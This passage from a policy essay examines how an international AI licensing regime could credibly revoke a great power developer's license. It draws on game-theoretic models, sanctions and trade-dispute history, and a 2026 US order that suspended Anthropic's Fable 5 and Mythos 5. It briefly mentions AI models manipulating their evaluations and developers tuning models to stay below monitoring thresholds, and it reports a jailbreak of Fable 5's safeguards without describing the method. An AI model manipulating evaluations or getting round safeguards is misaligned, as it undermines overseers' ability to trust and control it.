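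Getting more members to join in the punishment would not be enough on its own. Drezner (2000), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and Multilateral Sanctions*, examined 110 episodes of economic sanctions. In 61 of them no other country cooperated with the main sanctioning state, and in only ten was the cooperation significant. Sanctions were no more likely to succeed when other countries joined in. The problem was that governments agreed to take part and then drifted back to trading with the target, which gave it a reason to wait.

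Coalitions held together better when an international organisation supported them. The organisation could reassure each government that the others were still taking part, help ministers resist lobbying at home, and arrange compensation for the members that lost most. This is a good argument for a standing licensing body over a coalition that assembles after each violation, even if the body cannot force any member to act. But the body would have to keep working during the dispute, which the UN's Iran committee failed to do.

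### Punishments that survive a second negotiation

After a violation, the members and the offender can renegotiate. They may all prefer carrying on as before to imposing the penalty, and a developer that foresees this will not fear the penalty. *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) examines which agreements are what economists call renegotiation-proof, meaning that the countries that have to punish do at least as well by punishing as by forgiving.

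In Barrett's model, each country decides whether to restrain itself, and the others can punish a country that cheats only by dropping their own restraint. Suppose restraint takes 10 from a country's payoff and adds 4 to the payoff of every country in the group, including its own.

- With three countries, full restraint is worth 3 × 4 − 10 = 2 to each. If one cheats, the other two would get 2 × 4 − 10 = −2 by continuing and 0 by giving up. They punish, so the threat is credible.
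- With four countries, full restraint is worth 6 to each. If one cheats, the other three still get 3 × 4 − 10 = 2 by continuing and 0 by giving up. They would sooner put up with the cheat, so the threat is empty.

If the benefit were 0.1 instead of 4, as many as 101 countries could sustain full restraint, but each would gain only 0.1 from it. Barrett concludes that nearly all the world's countries can fully cooperate only when they gain little by it. The more countries there are, the more they hurt themselves by abandoning the agreement to punish a single offender.

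The result depends on how narrowly the punishment can be targeted. A licensing regime could shut out one developer and keep its limits on all the others. The Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, restricts trade between members and non-members, and Barrett sees this as a crucial difference from the Kyoto climate agreement. The theory also has strange implications. *Renegotiation Proofness and Climate Agreements*, which describes an experiment on the theory, points out that it predicts more cooperation when cooperating costs more.

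The threat to punish is easier to believe when there are only two parties and each can respond to a violation by protecting itself. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in frontier development between a leading country and a rival six months behind. With illustrative payoffs, each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. If one advances in secret while the other keeps pausing, the first gets 3.2 and the second gets 0.6. A country that discovers the violation in time does better by racing (1.0) than by waiting (0.6), so it will restart its own programme. The model does not allow for a second negotiation.

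Because the response is credible, even poor detection can deter cheating. Gan calculates that a 32% chance of catching a cheat in time is enough, because the expected payoff from cheating is then about 2.5 (0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2), the same as from complying. At that level, a country that cheated anyway would still succeed about two times in three. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) similarly argues that an agreement either side can quickly abandon may be more stable than it looks, because the other side can abandon it just as quickly.

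The credibility does not last. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a cheat who starts later needs less time to catch up. In Gan's example, the rival would need 12 months if it started cheating at the beginning of the pause, 8.6 if it started after a year and 5.7 after two years. As that time shrinks, the two countries need more monitoring to deter cheating, and beyond month 18.9 the monitoring would cost them more than they gain from the agreement. Gan also assumes that every finding is truthful, so nobody in the model disputes the evidence.

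In Gan's model, the penalty for breaking the agreement is the race it was meant to prevent. Gan sets the chance of catastrophe at 10% if both governments pause and 40% if both race. Governments that believed these figures would have strong reason to renegotiate before they resumed racing, which is the weakness Barrett identified.

Permanent revocation has the same problem. Suppose the 100 that a developer loses through revocation is spread over five years, at 20 a year. If the members let it back in after one year because they miss its services, it loses only 20, so a violation that gained it 30 was worthwhile. A fixed suspension, after which the developer returns automatically, would leave less to bargain over, but it would need to last more than 18 months to outweigh the same gain.

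It may also help to give the job of punishing to whoever loses least by doing it. *How to Agree Without Agreeing* (2026) simulates parties with vetoes and describes roles in which one party keeps pressing its demands and stands ready to veto the other's proposals, while the other proposes only modest terms. The party that holds the threat then loses nothing by punishing. Up to 52% of the simulated pairs learned roles like these, but in one setting none of the 75 pairs that learned them passed the full test of credibility.

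### Devices that make a penalty easier to impose

Treaty drafters could use four devices to change what members have to do after a violation, and each would solve a different part of the problem.

Graduated penalties start small and grow with each offence. The political economist Elinor Ostrom found them in communities that had successfully managed shared resources such as fisheries and pastures. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) applies her principle to a repeated game in which each player's punishment rises with its count of past violations. The count can fall over time so that an early mistake is forgiven. The members are likely to impose the early penalties because doing so requires little sacrifice, and honest errors do not lead to disaster.

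Escalating fines do little to deter the first offences. Suppose the fines are 10, 20 and 40 and each violation gains 30. The developer would violate twice, keep 30 after paying both fines, and stop before the third. If the count of past violations also falls over time, it can wait and begin again. With frontier AI, one illegal training run might be all that a developer wants. The penalty would therefore have to depend on the size of the violation as well as the number of violations, so that a run at ten times the limit led straight to suspension.

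With a deposit, the developer places money with an outside holder when it receives its license and forfeits the money if the members find a violation. The members could impose this penalty with almost no harm to themselves, because nobody has to collect money from a hostile government and no customer loses a service. In the worked game, with D at 0.8 and F at 0.5, a deposit of more than 75 would deter a violation that gained 30.

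That is two and a half times the gain, and a lead in frontier AI could be worth more than any company can afford to set aside. A government could also reimburse its developer for a forfeited deposit. It might deposit the money itself, which would at least give it a reason to supervise the company. If the members shared the forfeited money, they would profit from finding violations, so the money should go elsewhere. As with automatic penalties, the home state would also fight the finding of a violation harder.

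Automatic triggers, which Goldschmidt wanted for nuclear safeguards, take the decision away from the members when they are most tempted to be lenient. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) proposes that the two governments agree in advance on warning signs, such as an unusual rise in computing or more sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate their evaluations. Specified development steps would slow or pause when the signs appeared. Wagman, who used to chair the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, thinks this would be easier to negotiate than a permanent speed limit, because neither country gains from losing control of its own systems.

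The drawback of automatic penalties is false alarms. Suppose ten developers are each checked every month, for a total of 120 checks a year. Each check catches 80% of real violations and wrongly flags 2% of honest developers. With one real violation a year, the members can expect 0.8 correct alarms and about 2.4 false ones, so three in four alarms would be false. A rule that revoked a license after each alarm would close about two innocent developers a year, and the members would soon repeal it. An alarm could safely trigger a short pause and an inspection, but the members would still have to decide whether to revoke the license. Developers would also learn where the thresholds are and train their models to stay just below them.

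A short license ends unless members vote to renew it, just as relief from UN sanctions on Iran ended unless the Security Council voted to continue it. Suppose that 15 governments decide by a majority of all members, so any decision needs eight votes. After a violation, six want to punish the developer, five want to protect it and four would prefer to stay out of it. If the license is permanent, revocation gets only six votes and the developer keeps its license. If the license has expired, renewal gets only five votes and the developer loses it. The four governments that stayed out have helped to punish the developer without voting against its home state, which should make retaliation against them less likely. Chip makers might be able to build the expiry into the hardware.

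Expiry solves the problem of getting enough governments to act, but losing the developer's services would hurt them just as much as before. In the worked game, the members would lose 50 by letting the license lapse and 20 by renewing it and imposing a fine, so they would renew. After a few years, renewal could become a formality.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, identifies two further weaknesses of fixed terms for whole agreements that also apply to licenses. Developers that expect a limit to lapse can spend the last months preparing to exceed it, and lobbyists know from the expiry date when to apply pressure. Finke still recommends a fixed period, after which an organisation created at its start would specify when development could safely resume. If developers' licenses expired on different dates, governments could not strike a single annual bargain to renew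 one another's licenses. But one developer at a time would be left without a license while its competitors carried on, and its government would be likely to see that as an attack.

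## Has an international body ever made a great power accept a penalty?

International bodies have ruled against great powers many times. The United States and Russia made concessions over steel, cotton, ozone-destroying chemicals and sport. When a ruling concerned a war or control of the sea, the United States and China ignored it. A frontier AI developer sells a commercial product that armies and spies also want, so either set of cases could be the better guide.

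### The United States after the Nicaragua judgment

In the early 1980s the United States trained, armed and paid the contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's Sandinista government, and a US agency laid mines in Nicaraguan ports. Nicaragua sued in April 1984 at the International Court of Justice. The United States argued that the Court had no jurisdiction, and stopped taking part in the case after the judges rejected that argument in November 1984.

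The Court gave judgment on 27 June 1986. By 12 votes to three it found that the United States had unlawfully intervened in Nicaragua and used force against it. The International Court of Justice's *Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (1986) sets out what the United States then had to do:

1. Stop the unlawful acts at once.
2. Compensate Nicaragua for the injury, in an amount that the Court would fix if the two governments could not agree.

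The United States did neither. On 18 October President Reagan signed a law that gave the contras another $100 million. Four days later Ambassador Vernon Walters defended this in New York. He argued that a court can judge only a state that has consented, and that the United States had not. Eleven of the other 14 members of the Security Council did not accept the Court's compulsory jurisdiction at all. Walters added that Nicaragua would negotiate seriously only under pressure, which the contras supplied. Both arguments appear in the UN Security Council's *Provisional Verbatim Record of the Two Thousand Seven Hundred and Sixteenth Meeting* (1986).

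The point about consent was weaker than it sounded, because the United States had accepted the Court's jurisdiction in 1946, with reservations. The judges had already decided that this acceptance covered the case, and the United States withdrew it only in October 1985, when the case was well under way.

Under Article 94 of the UN Charter, a government that wins a case at the International Court of Justice can ask the Security Council to enforce the judgment. Nicaragua did so in 1986 after winning its case against the United States, and India's representative thought it was perhaps the first country to try. The United States vetoed draft resolutions on 31 July and 28 October, although 11 members voted for each (UN Security Council, *Meetings conducted by the Security Council in 1986*). The October draft only called for full and immediate compliance (Security Council Report, *S/18428*). The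 UN General Assembly made the same demand in *Judgment of the International Court of Justice of 27 June 1986* (1986), which passed by 94 votes to three with 47 abstentions, and the United States ignored that too. Military aid to the contras ended in early 1988 because the House of Representatives voted down a request for more.

Nicaragua filed its claim for compensation in March 1988, but in 1990 its voters replaced the Sandinistas with a government that Washington supported. The International Court of Justice's *Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (1991) records that the new government dropped the case in September 1991 and that the State Department's lawyer welcomed the decision. Nicaragua's letter to the Court cited agreements with the United States on Nicaragua's economic development (*Discontinuance by Nicaragua of Case Against the United States* (1992)). The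 judges never set the amount of compensation. Nicaragua was the only party with a claim to press, and it needed American help more than a ruling on compensation. A small member of a licensing regime might abandon a complaint against an American or Chinese developer for the same reason.

### China after the South China Sea award

In 2013 the Philippines began an arbitration against China under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which both had joined. China refused to take part, arguing that the real dispute was about who owned certain islands and reefs, which the Convention does not cover, and that the two governments had agreed to negotiate. The Convention lets the tribunal decide whether it has jurisdiction, and the tribunal decided that it did.

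On 12 July 2016 the five arbitrators ruled unanimously, mostly in favor of the Philippines. According to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The South China Sea Arbitration* (2016), they found no legal basis for China's claim to historic rights over resources inside the "nine-dash line", which encircles most of the sea. They also found that China had interfered with Philippine fishing and oil exploration, and had built artificial islands in the Philippines' exclusive economic zone. The award was final and binding, but the Convention provides no penalty for ignoring it.

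Three years later the Asia Maritime Transparency Initiative (AMTI), a Washington research project, checked China's conduct against 11 parts of the award. AMTI's *Failing or Incomplete* found China in compliance with two. China had let Filipinos fish around the outside of Scarborough Shoal, apparently as a gesture to President Duterte, who had played down the award in the hope of better relations. It had also stopped building islands in the area because it had run out of room. The award had little to do with either change. Full compliance would have required China to abandon its naval and air base at Mischief Reef or ask the Philippines for permission to stay.

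China still rejects the 2016 South China Sea award. Its spokesman called the award "illegal, null and void" in the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 14, 2026* (2026), and China still controls Scarborough Shoal, according to Radio Free Asia's *Philippines marks 10 years since historic South China Sea court ruling* (2026). For the tenth anniversary, 14 governments, including the United States, Japan and Germany, urged the parties to abide by the award. The German Federal Foreign Office's *Joint Statement on the Tenth Anniversary* (2026) sets out no consequence if China does not.

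China has meanwhile penalised people on the Philippine side. Collinson (2026) reports that Hong Kong refused entry in 2019 to Albert del Rosario, a former Philippine foreign secretary closely tied to the arbitration, after he had filed a complaint with the International Criminal Court about Chinese officials. In 2025 China barred Francis Tolentino, a former senator who had sponsored the law defining the Philippines' maritime zones. Inspectors and delegates who found against a Chinese AI developer could expect similar treatment.

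Fulcrum's *The 2016 South China Sea Arbitration Award Did Not Fail* (2026) accepts that China "plainly did not" comply, but argues that the award made the law of the sea the region's main framework for contesting maritime claims. A finding against an AI developer might similarly have a slow influence, for example by making some governments less willing to buy its services, but it would do little about models the developer had already trained.

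### Steel and cotton

The World Trade Organization (WTO) has done better, at least in cases the United States lost. In March 2002 President Bush put tariffs of up to 30% on imported steel for three years. The European Union and seven other members complained, and in November 2003 the WTO's Appellate Body confirmed that the tariffs broke the rules. The EU was ready to impose duties on about $2.2 billion of American exports, and had picked products from states that would matter in the 2004 election, such as citrus fruit from Florida. Bush lifted the tariffs on 4 December, days before the duties would have begun.

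Bush said the tariffs had achieved their purpose. American manufacturers that used steel had also been complaining about prices, so the ruling was probably only part of the reason he lifted them. The United States paid nothing for the 20 months in which it had broken the rules, since WTO remedies apply only to violations that continue. A frontier AI developer could finish a training run and profit from the model in less time.

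The cotton case took much longer. Brazil complained in 2002 about American subsidies to cotton growers and won in 2005. Congress repealed one subsidy in 2006 and kept others. In 2009 WTO arbitrators allowed Brazil to retaliate, by about $830 million for the first year. They also let it suspend some American patents and copyrights if the amount passed a threshold. This made the threat more credible, because tariffs would have raised prices for Brazilians, while ignoring a drug patent would have lowered them.

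Brazil published its list of targets for retaliation in March 2010. The United States then agreed to pay a Brazilian cotton fund $147.3 million a year, and Brazil did not retaliate. The United States stopped paying in 2013 and settled the case in 2014 with a single payment of $300 million, after a new farm law had replaced some of the disputed subsidies with an insurance scheme.

For several years, the United States in effect paid Brazil to tolerate a violation. That is acceptable in trade, where the harm is lost sales and money can make up for it. If an AI developer could buy off the members whose votes would revoke its license, it could keep training a model that inspectors thought dangerous.

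Enforcing states could follow Brazil's approach and stop protecting a sanctioned developer's patents and copyrights in their territory. Their own companies might welcome this. But a developer that keeps its models secret depends much less on patents than a drug company does.

### The appeal body and a second steel case

The United States had complained for years that the WTO's Appellate Body overran its 90-day deadline, treated its past rulings as binding precedent and imposed obligations that members had never accepted. The Obama administration blocked one member's reappointment in 2016. The Trump administration then blocked all appointments, and the body has been unable to hear new appeals since December 2019. The Biden administration kept the block in place, as has the second Trump administration.

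This mattered when the WTO next ruled on American steel tariffs. In 2018 Trump imposed a 25% tariff, this time on grounds of national security. The EU responded within months with duties on about €2.8 billion of American goods, more than it had threatened in 2003, but the tariff stayed. In December 2022 WTO panels found that the security exception did not justify it. The Biden administration refused to remove the duties and said a WTO panel had no authority to second-guess a member's security decisions. It appealed to the Appellate Body, which could no longer hear cases, and the pending appeal kept the ruling from taking effect. In June 2025 Trump raised the tariff on most foreign steel to 50%.

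The two steel cases involved the same product, the same organisation and much the same violation. Bush had not claimed that national security was at stake. The security claim cannot explain the whole difference in outcome, because Bush also could not have escaped the ruling by appealing, and governments had become more hostile to free trade by 2022. But any government defending a frontier AI developer would claim national security from the first day.

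The EU, China and a group of other WTO members have run their own appeal procedure since 2020. It applies only to disputes between members that have joined, and the United States has not joined.

### Three penalties on Russia

The Montreal Protocol set a deadline of January 1996 for industrial countries to stop producing CFCs, gases used in refrigerators and aerosols that damage the ozone layer. In 1995 Russia told the other members that it would miss the deadline. They responded that December with a mixture of help and restriction:

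- Russia would receive international funding to convert its industry, provided that it reported its data and showed progress.
- It could export the chemicals only to other former Soviet states, which were not to resell them.

Russia objected to the export limits, and the other members adopted them anyway. The Global Environment Facility, an international fund, gave about $60 million, and ten governments paid to close the seven factories that made the chemicals. Production stopped at the end of 2000, almost five years late, and in the meantime smugglers supplied Western black markets. Russia's economy had collapsed, and its government wanted the money and had little attachment to the factories. This is the case that best fits Chayes and Chayes's argument that many breaches happen because states lack the means to comply.

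The Financial Action Task Force suspended Russia on 24 February 2023, a year after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. It had never suspended a member before. Russia could no longer attend meetings or help write the standards, but it still had to follow them, and it kept its place in a regional group for Eurasia. Ukraine also asked for the harsher penalty of blacklisting, a signal to banks everywhere to treat a country's transactions as high-risk, but the members repeatedly declined. Russia condemned the suspension and carried on with the war. Members were willing to suspend Russia because this did them no harm, but they would not impose a penalty that would have disrupted their own trade.

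The World Anti-Doping Agency, which governments and sports bodies fund jointly, went further against Russia. After investigators exposed a doping scheme that involved Russian officials, the agency found that data from a Moscow laboratory had been deleted and altered before being handed over. In December 2019 it declared its Russian counterpart non-compliant and proposed four years of sanctions, including a ban on the Russian flag and anthem at major events.

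Russia's anti-doping agency contested the penalty, delaying it for a year. In December 2020 the Court of Arbitration for Sport accepted that the data had been manipulated but halved the term to two years, citing proportionality and the interests of younger athletes. It also let competitors wear the word "Russia" if the words "neutral athlete" were equally prominent. At the Tokyo Olympics in 2021 the Russians competed under the initials of their Olympic committee, ROC, and won 71 medals.

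Russia served this penalty because the organisers controlled entry to the events, so no Russian official had to carry it out. But the sanctions restricted the country's symbols far more than its teams, and a licensing regime that closed a company while its engineers carried on working would achieve about as much.

### Stakes, consent and who pays

| Case | At stake for the state | Could others act without its consent? | Who bore the penalty | Result |
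|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nicaragua, 1986 | A proxy war | No, because of the American veto | Nobody | The United States refused, and Nicaragua gave up in 1991 |
| South China Sea, 2016 | Bases, fishing, oil and gas | Only outside the Convention, and few tried | Nobody | China refused |
| Steel, 2003 | Tariffs due to end in 2005 | Yes, with duties | None imposed; American exporters under threat | The United States lifted the tariffs |
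| Cotton, 2009–2014 | Farm subsidies | Yes, with duties and loss of patent protection | American taxpayers | The United States paid and changed some subsidies |
| Steel, 2018–2022 | Tariffs that Washington tied to security | Yes, with duties | American exporters | The United States refused |
| Ozone, 1995–2000 | Ageing chemical factories | Partly, through aid and export limits | Russian producers | Russia complied, late and with foreign money |
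| Financial Action Task Force, 2023 | A seat | Yes | The Russian state | Russia lost the seat and changed nothing |
| Doping, 2019–2022 | Flag, anthem and prestige | Yes, organisers decided who could enter | Russia's agency and teams | Russia served half the proposed term |

The best available explanation for these results is that a great power gives way when it has little at stake. In 2003 the EU threatened about 0.3% of American goods exports, which was enough because Bush had little reason to keep his steel tariffs. The EU's larger retaliation in 2018 achieved nothing because the US government wanted its tariffs more. A frontier AI developer matters far more to its home state than steel does, and Washington already uses one for intelligence work.

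It also helps if others can apply the penalty on their own territory. The United States gave ground over steel in 2003 and over cotton when it faced penalties of this kind, as did Russia over chemicals and sport. The rulings on Nicaragua and the South China Sea, by contrast, could take effect only if the losing state obeyed. But the second steel case and Russia's suspension in 2023 show that acting without the target's consent does not guarantee a result. If an AI license were revoked, enforcing states could refuse to sell chips or buy services, but only the home state could switch off a data centre on its own soil.

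Whether the penalty fell on the state or on a body it backed seems to have mattered less. Russia's anti-doping agency could appeal in its own name, which gave Moscow some distance from the finding, while the members of the Montreal Protocol dealt with Russia as a state. Russia partially complied in both cases. An AI company's separate identity might still let its government distance itself from a violation, as South Korea's government did from its scientists' work in 2004. These cases cannot settle the point, because none involved an international body trying to close a private company that a great power relied on.

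### The lack of a military precedent

In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) looked for a closer match among arms treaties since the mid-nineteenth century and found no clear example of major powers agreeing to restrict the development of a powerful military technology that had no military substitute. Smaller states have accepted such limits, for instance on nuclear weapons, but they could rely on a great power for protection, which great powers themselves cannot do.

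Three treaties look like exceptions, and Emery-Xu and colleagues explain each of them away:

- The Biological Weapons Convention banned a whole class of weapon. But germs could harm the side that used them, and the major powers already had nuclear weapons, which were better. The treaty has no inspections, and the Soviet Union flagrantly broke it.
- The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit, which the superpowers had largely lost interest in. Space is also easy to watch, and the treaty limited deployment, which a rival can answer quickly, while leaving development alone.
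- The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences that would not have changed the strategic balance at the time. Once they began to look workable, the United States withdrew.

The argument applies to revocation because one of the regimes that Emery-Xu and colleagues consider would, like licensing, make large training runs impossible without an international body's permission. They say such a regime requires monitoring that catches a violation before it shifts the balance of power, and confidence among states that they could stop the offending programme in time, by force if necessary. They also doubt that great powers would admit the inspectors. A cyber weapon may be useless once a rival has examined it, whereas a government loses no warheads by letting a rival count them.

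That view may be too pessimistic about inspectors. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union scrapped all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and each posted inspectors outside a missile plant in the other's territory for years. Both kept missiles on submarines and aircraft, so the treaty fits the rule about substitutes, but it also shows that great powers have accepted intrusive checks on their own soil.

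The rule also rests on few cases. Hardly any technologies have been both militarily decisive and without a substitute, and governments have seldom tried to negotiate limits on them. Reagan and Gorbachev discussed sweeping nuclear limits at Reykjavik in 1986 and failed to agree, but one failure doesn't prove that agreement is impossible.

A single revocation would also be easier for a great power to accept than the bans that Emery-Xu and colleagues have in mind. If the United States had four licensed developers and lost one, it could turn to the other three. If the banned company was six months ahead of its nearest American competitor, the government would lose about six months, and perhaps less if it moved its contracts quickly. A country with one strong developer would have no domestic substitute, so the threat would be most believable against states with several licensees and least believable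 against states with only one. Having several licensees would not help if foreign rivals were close behind, because a six-month setback might then end the country's lead.

Emery-Xu and colleagues see a stronger precedent for a club modeled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose leading members would keep the technology out of other hands and agree on norms for using it. They also revive the early nuclear-age idea of an international monopoly, and think it is too soon to choose between the two. Neither scheme would require revoking the license of a great power's developer, because a club would leave its leading members largely free and a monopoly would have no competing developers to punish.

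### The sceptics and the replies

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that a treaty would bind the United States, where courts enforce the law, and leave China free to cheat. They put the chance that any treaty would limit frontier work in autocratic states at "essentially zero". They also call verification nearly impossible, because the same model can draft a legal brief and a phishing campaign without any change an inspector could see. As a precedent, they cite the Treaty of Versailles, when the Allies knew that Germany was breaking the disarmament terms but lacked the will to act. They want the United States to deny chips and know-how to its rivals and move as fast as it can. They disclose that an AI model, Claude, largely wrote the middle section of their article, which contains much of the argument about verification.

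The claim about American compliance is too generous. The United States ignored the Nicaragua judgment and the 2022 steel rulings, and its courts did not stop it. In 2004 the International Court of Justice ordered the United States to review the convictions of 51 Mexicans whom American police had not told of their right to consular help. The US Supreme Court held in 2008 that American courts could not enforce the order without an act of Congress, and Texas executed one of the men that summer. Chinese and American negotiators have equal reason to doubt each other's promises.

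Their argument about verification is right about how people use a model but less convincing about how developers train one. They say that computing power is not open to inspections or ceilings, yet their policy depends on the United States tracking where advanced chips go. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that watching goods cross a border intrudes less than watching what happens inside a country. But a government that could trace chips well enough to deny them to China would already have much of the information needed to audit a licensed data centre.

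Perry World House's essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) concludes overall that traditional arms control is poorly suited to AI that matches human abilities in all areas, and proposes alternatives such as an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses. In *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI*, Kritski and Almeida (2026) say that AI capabilities are hard to measure and change very quickly, and for that reason they regard the lack of shared rules between the two AI superpowers as an urgent problem.

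*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) uses the sceptics' own assumptions to argue against racing to build superintelligence. Those assumptions are that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and put survival first. If both are true, a rival that saw itself losing the race would have strong reason to start a war before it ended. Katzke and Futerman also argue that racing would raise the risk of developers losing control of their systems and would endanger liberal democracy at home.

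This reply explains why governments might accept limits, but not how anyone would enforce them against a great power that changed its mind. It also depends on leaders believing that their own side's AI is dangerous, as well as their rival's. A government that did believe this would have its own reasons to stop a reckless developer, whatever an international body ordered.

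## Would a government shut down its own leading AI company?

An international body has no police of its own, so the home state would have to shut down the developer. The state's courts could freeze the company's accounts, and its officials could cancel the visas of the company's foreign engineers. Other states enforcing the revocation could shut only the data centres on their own territory, so a developer that trained its models at home could keep going on the chips it already had.

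Execution, the fourth of the five steps in revoking a license, therefore normally depends on whether the home state will act against a company it may rely on.

### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

The US government came closest to doing this in June 2026. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted organisations. Both ran on the same underlying model, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software, but Fable 5 had safeguards that blocked most requests of that kind. Anthropic had told the government several times that the release was coming and had heard no objection, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Events then moved quickly:

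- 11 June: Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors.
- 12 June, 1 pm in Washington: officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to the company's side.
- 5:21 pm: Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a letter requiring a license before any foreign national could use either model. This applied inside the United States too, and to Anthropic's own employees.
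- About 10 pm: Anthropic took both models offline for everyone, because it could not reliably check its users' nationality.
- 26 June: the Commerce Department let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again.
- 30 June: the department lifted the order, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

Lutnick's letter gave no details of the security concern. Officials feared that attackers could use the jailbreak to access the hacking abilities that the safeguards were meant to block. David Sacks, a White House adviser, compared the result to a working cyber weapon.

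Anthropic replied that Amazon's researchers had only got the model to find minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) later reported that every model the company tested, including much weaker ones, could reproduce the single working exploit in Amazon's report. Anthropic's earlier *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that no developer can prevent every jailbreak, so applying the same standard across the industry would stop all new releases. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a process set out in law and based on technical facts.

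The two sides also disagree about whether Anthropic could have avoided the order. Sacks said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. The company's side said the first warning came with the 90-minute deadline and no explanation of the threat.

### The legal basis

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell one company, privately and with immediate effect, that it needs a license for a particular export. The department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that Lutnick relied on a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, and on a law allowing interim controls on emerging technology. He applied both to foreigners of every nationality.

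The harder question is whether using a model counts as exporting it. Under American rules, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States has in effect exported it to that person's country. But someone who sends Fable 5 a question receives only an answer, not the weights, which are the numbers that make up the model. The department has long treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. It could argue that a rival can collect enough of a model's answers to train an imitation. The Harvard analysis finds this argument weak because the rules on releases to foreigners inside the country exempt compiled software, even though a skilled engineer can recover some of the original code from it.

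In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) calls the government's legal framework plausible on its face, since export law clearly covers the weights and might cover some dangerous answers. Rozenshtein doubts that it covers all remote use, and notes that the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that members thought existing law did not cover it.

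A customer, Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the executive needs clear permission from Congress for a step of this size. The government lifted the order a week later, so the courts had little time to test that argument. A permanent revocation would have to survive a full trial and appeals, and the legal basis that supported the order for 18 days might not be enough.

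### The charge of political motive

Relations between the administration and Anthropic were already bad. After the company's dispute with the Pentagon earlier in the year, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its models, and the Pentagon labeled it a supply-chain risk, a designation no American business had received before. In March a federal judge blocked the Pentagon's measures and called the reasoning behind them "Orwellian", according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic* (2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with comparable hacking abilities, though an official told Axios that no other model had reached the level of Mythos.

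There is also evidence of real alarm. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, relay a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency had been pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to the list of Mythos users that officials had approved, including a South Korean telecoms company that the administration suspected of ties to China. Some observers thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, quotes a security researcher who said that a company that keeps describing its product as a munition will eventually find a government that believes it.

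Hostility and alarm could both have contributed to the order against Anthropic. Several of the officials who punished the company disliked it, which made the order politically easy. The case is therefore weaker evidence about what they would do to a developer they favoured.

### The terms and the cost to users

Lutnick lifted the order after Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. He kept the right to reimpose the restrictions if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless coding requests. It promised the government computing power for official tests and earlier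 access to its most capable models.

Customers had no warning. Legion LegalTech, a California company that makes software for lawyers, employs developers in Canada and had built its product on Anthropic's models. In its complaint it called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential". *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute lost access while it was testing the models. Under a licensing regime the institute might be one of the inspectors, and a home state that cut off foreign access to a model would also end foreign inspections of it. Some European lawmakers described the American power to cut off access as a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to build its own AI.

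### How far the case resembles a revocation

The US government secured a worldwide shutdown little more than a day after a phone call. Anthropic, which investors then valued at $965 billion, rejected the government's reasoning but complied less than five hours after receiving the letter. Lutnick's warning of civil and criminal penalties was enough, without police or a judge, because American prosecutors and courts could enforce it. A letter from an international agency would carry no such threat unless the home state adopted it.

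The order also changed how other companies behaved. Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 model only to selected partners, and it waited until July for approval of a broad launch. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* cites this as proof that a supposedly voluntary scheme had become compulsory. Publicly punishing one company had made the government's threat credible to the next, so the government did not need a second order.

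In other respects the case is far from a revocation. Anthropic belongs to private investors, and the order covered only two models. The company could still train new models and sell its older ones. No foreign government or international body had asked for the order, which was meant to keep the technology away from foreigners. American citizens could lawfully have kept using both models if Anthropic had been able to identify them. Washington also wanted the dispute to end because, as Rozenshtein observes, a long ban could have shaken confidence in the whole American AI industry. A permanent closure would damage confidence more, and the government could not repair that damage by accepting a new filter.

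### Ant Group

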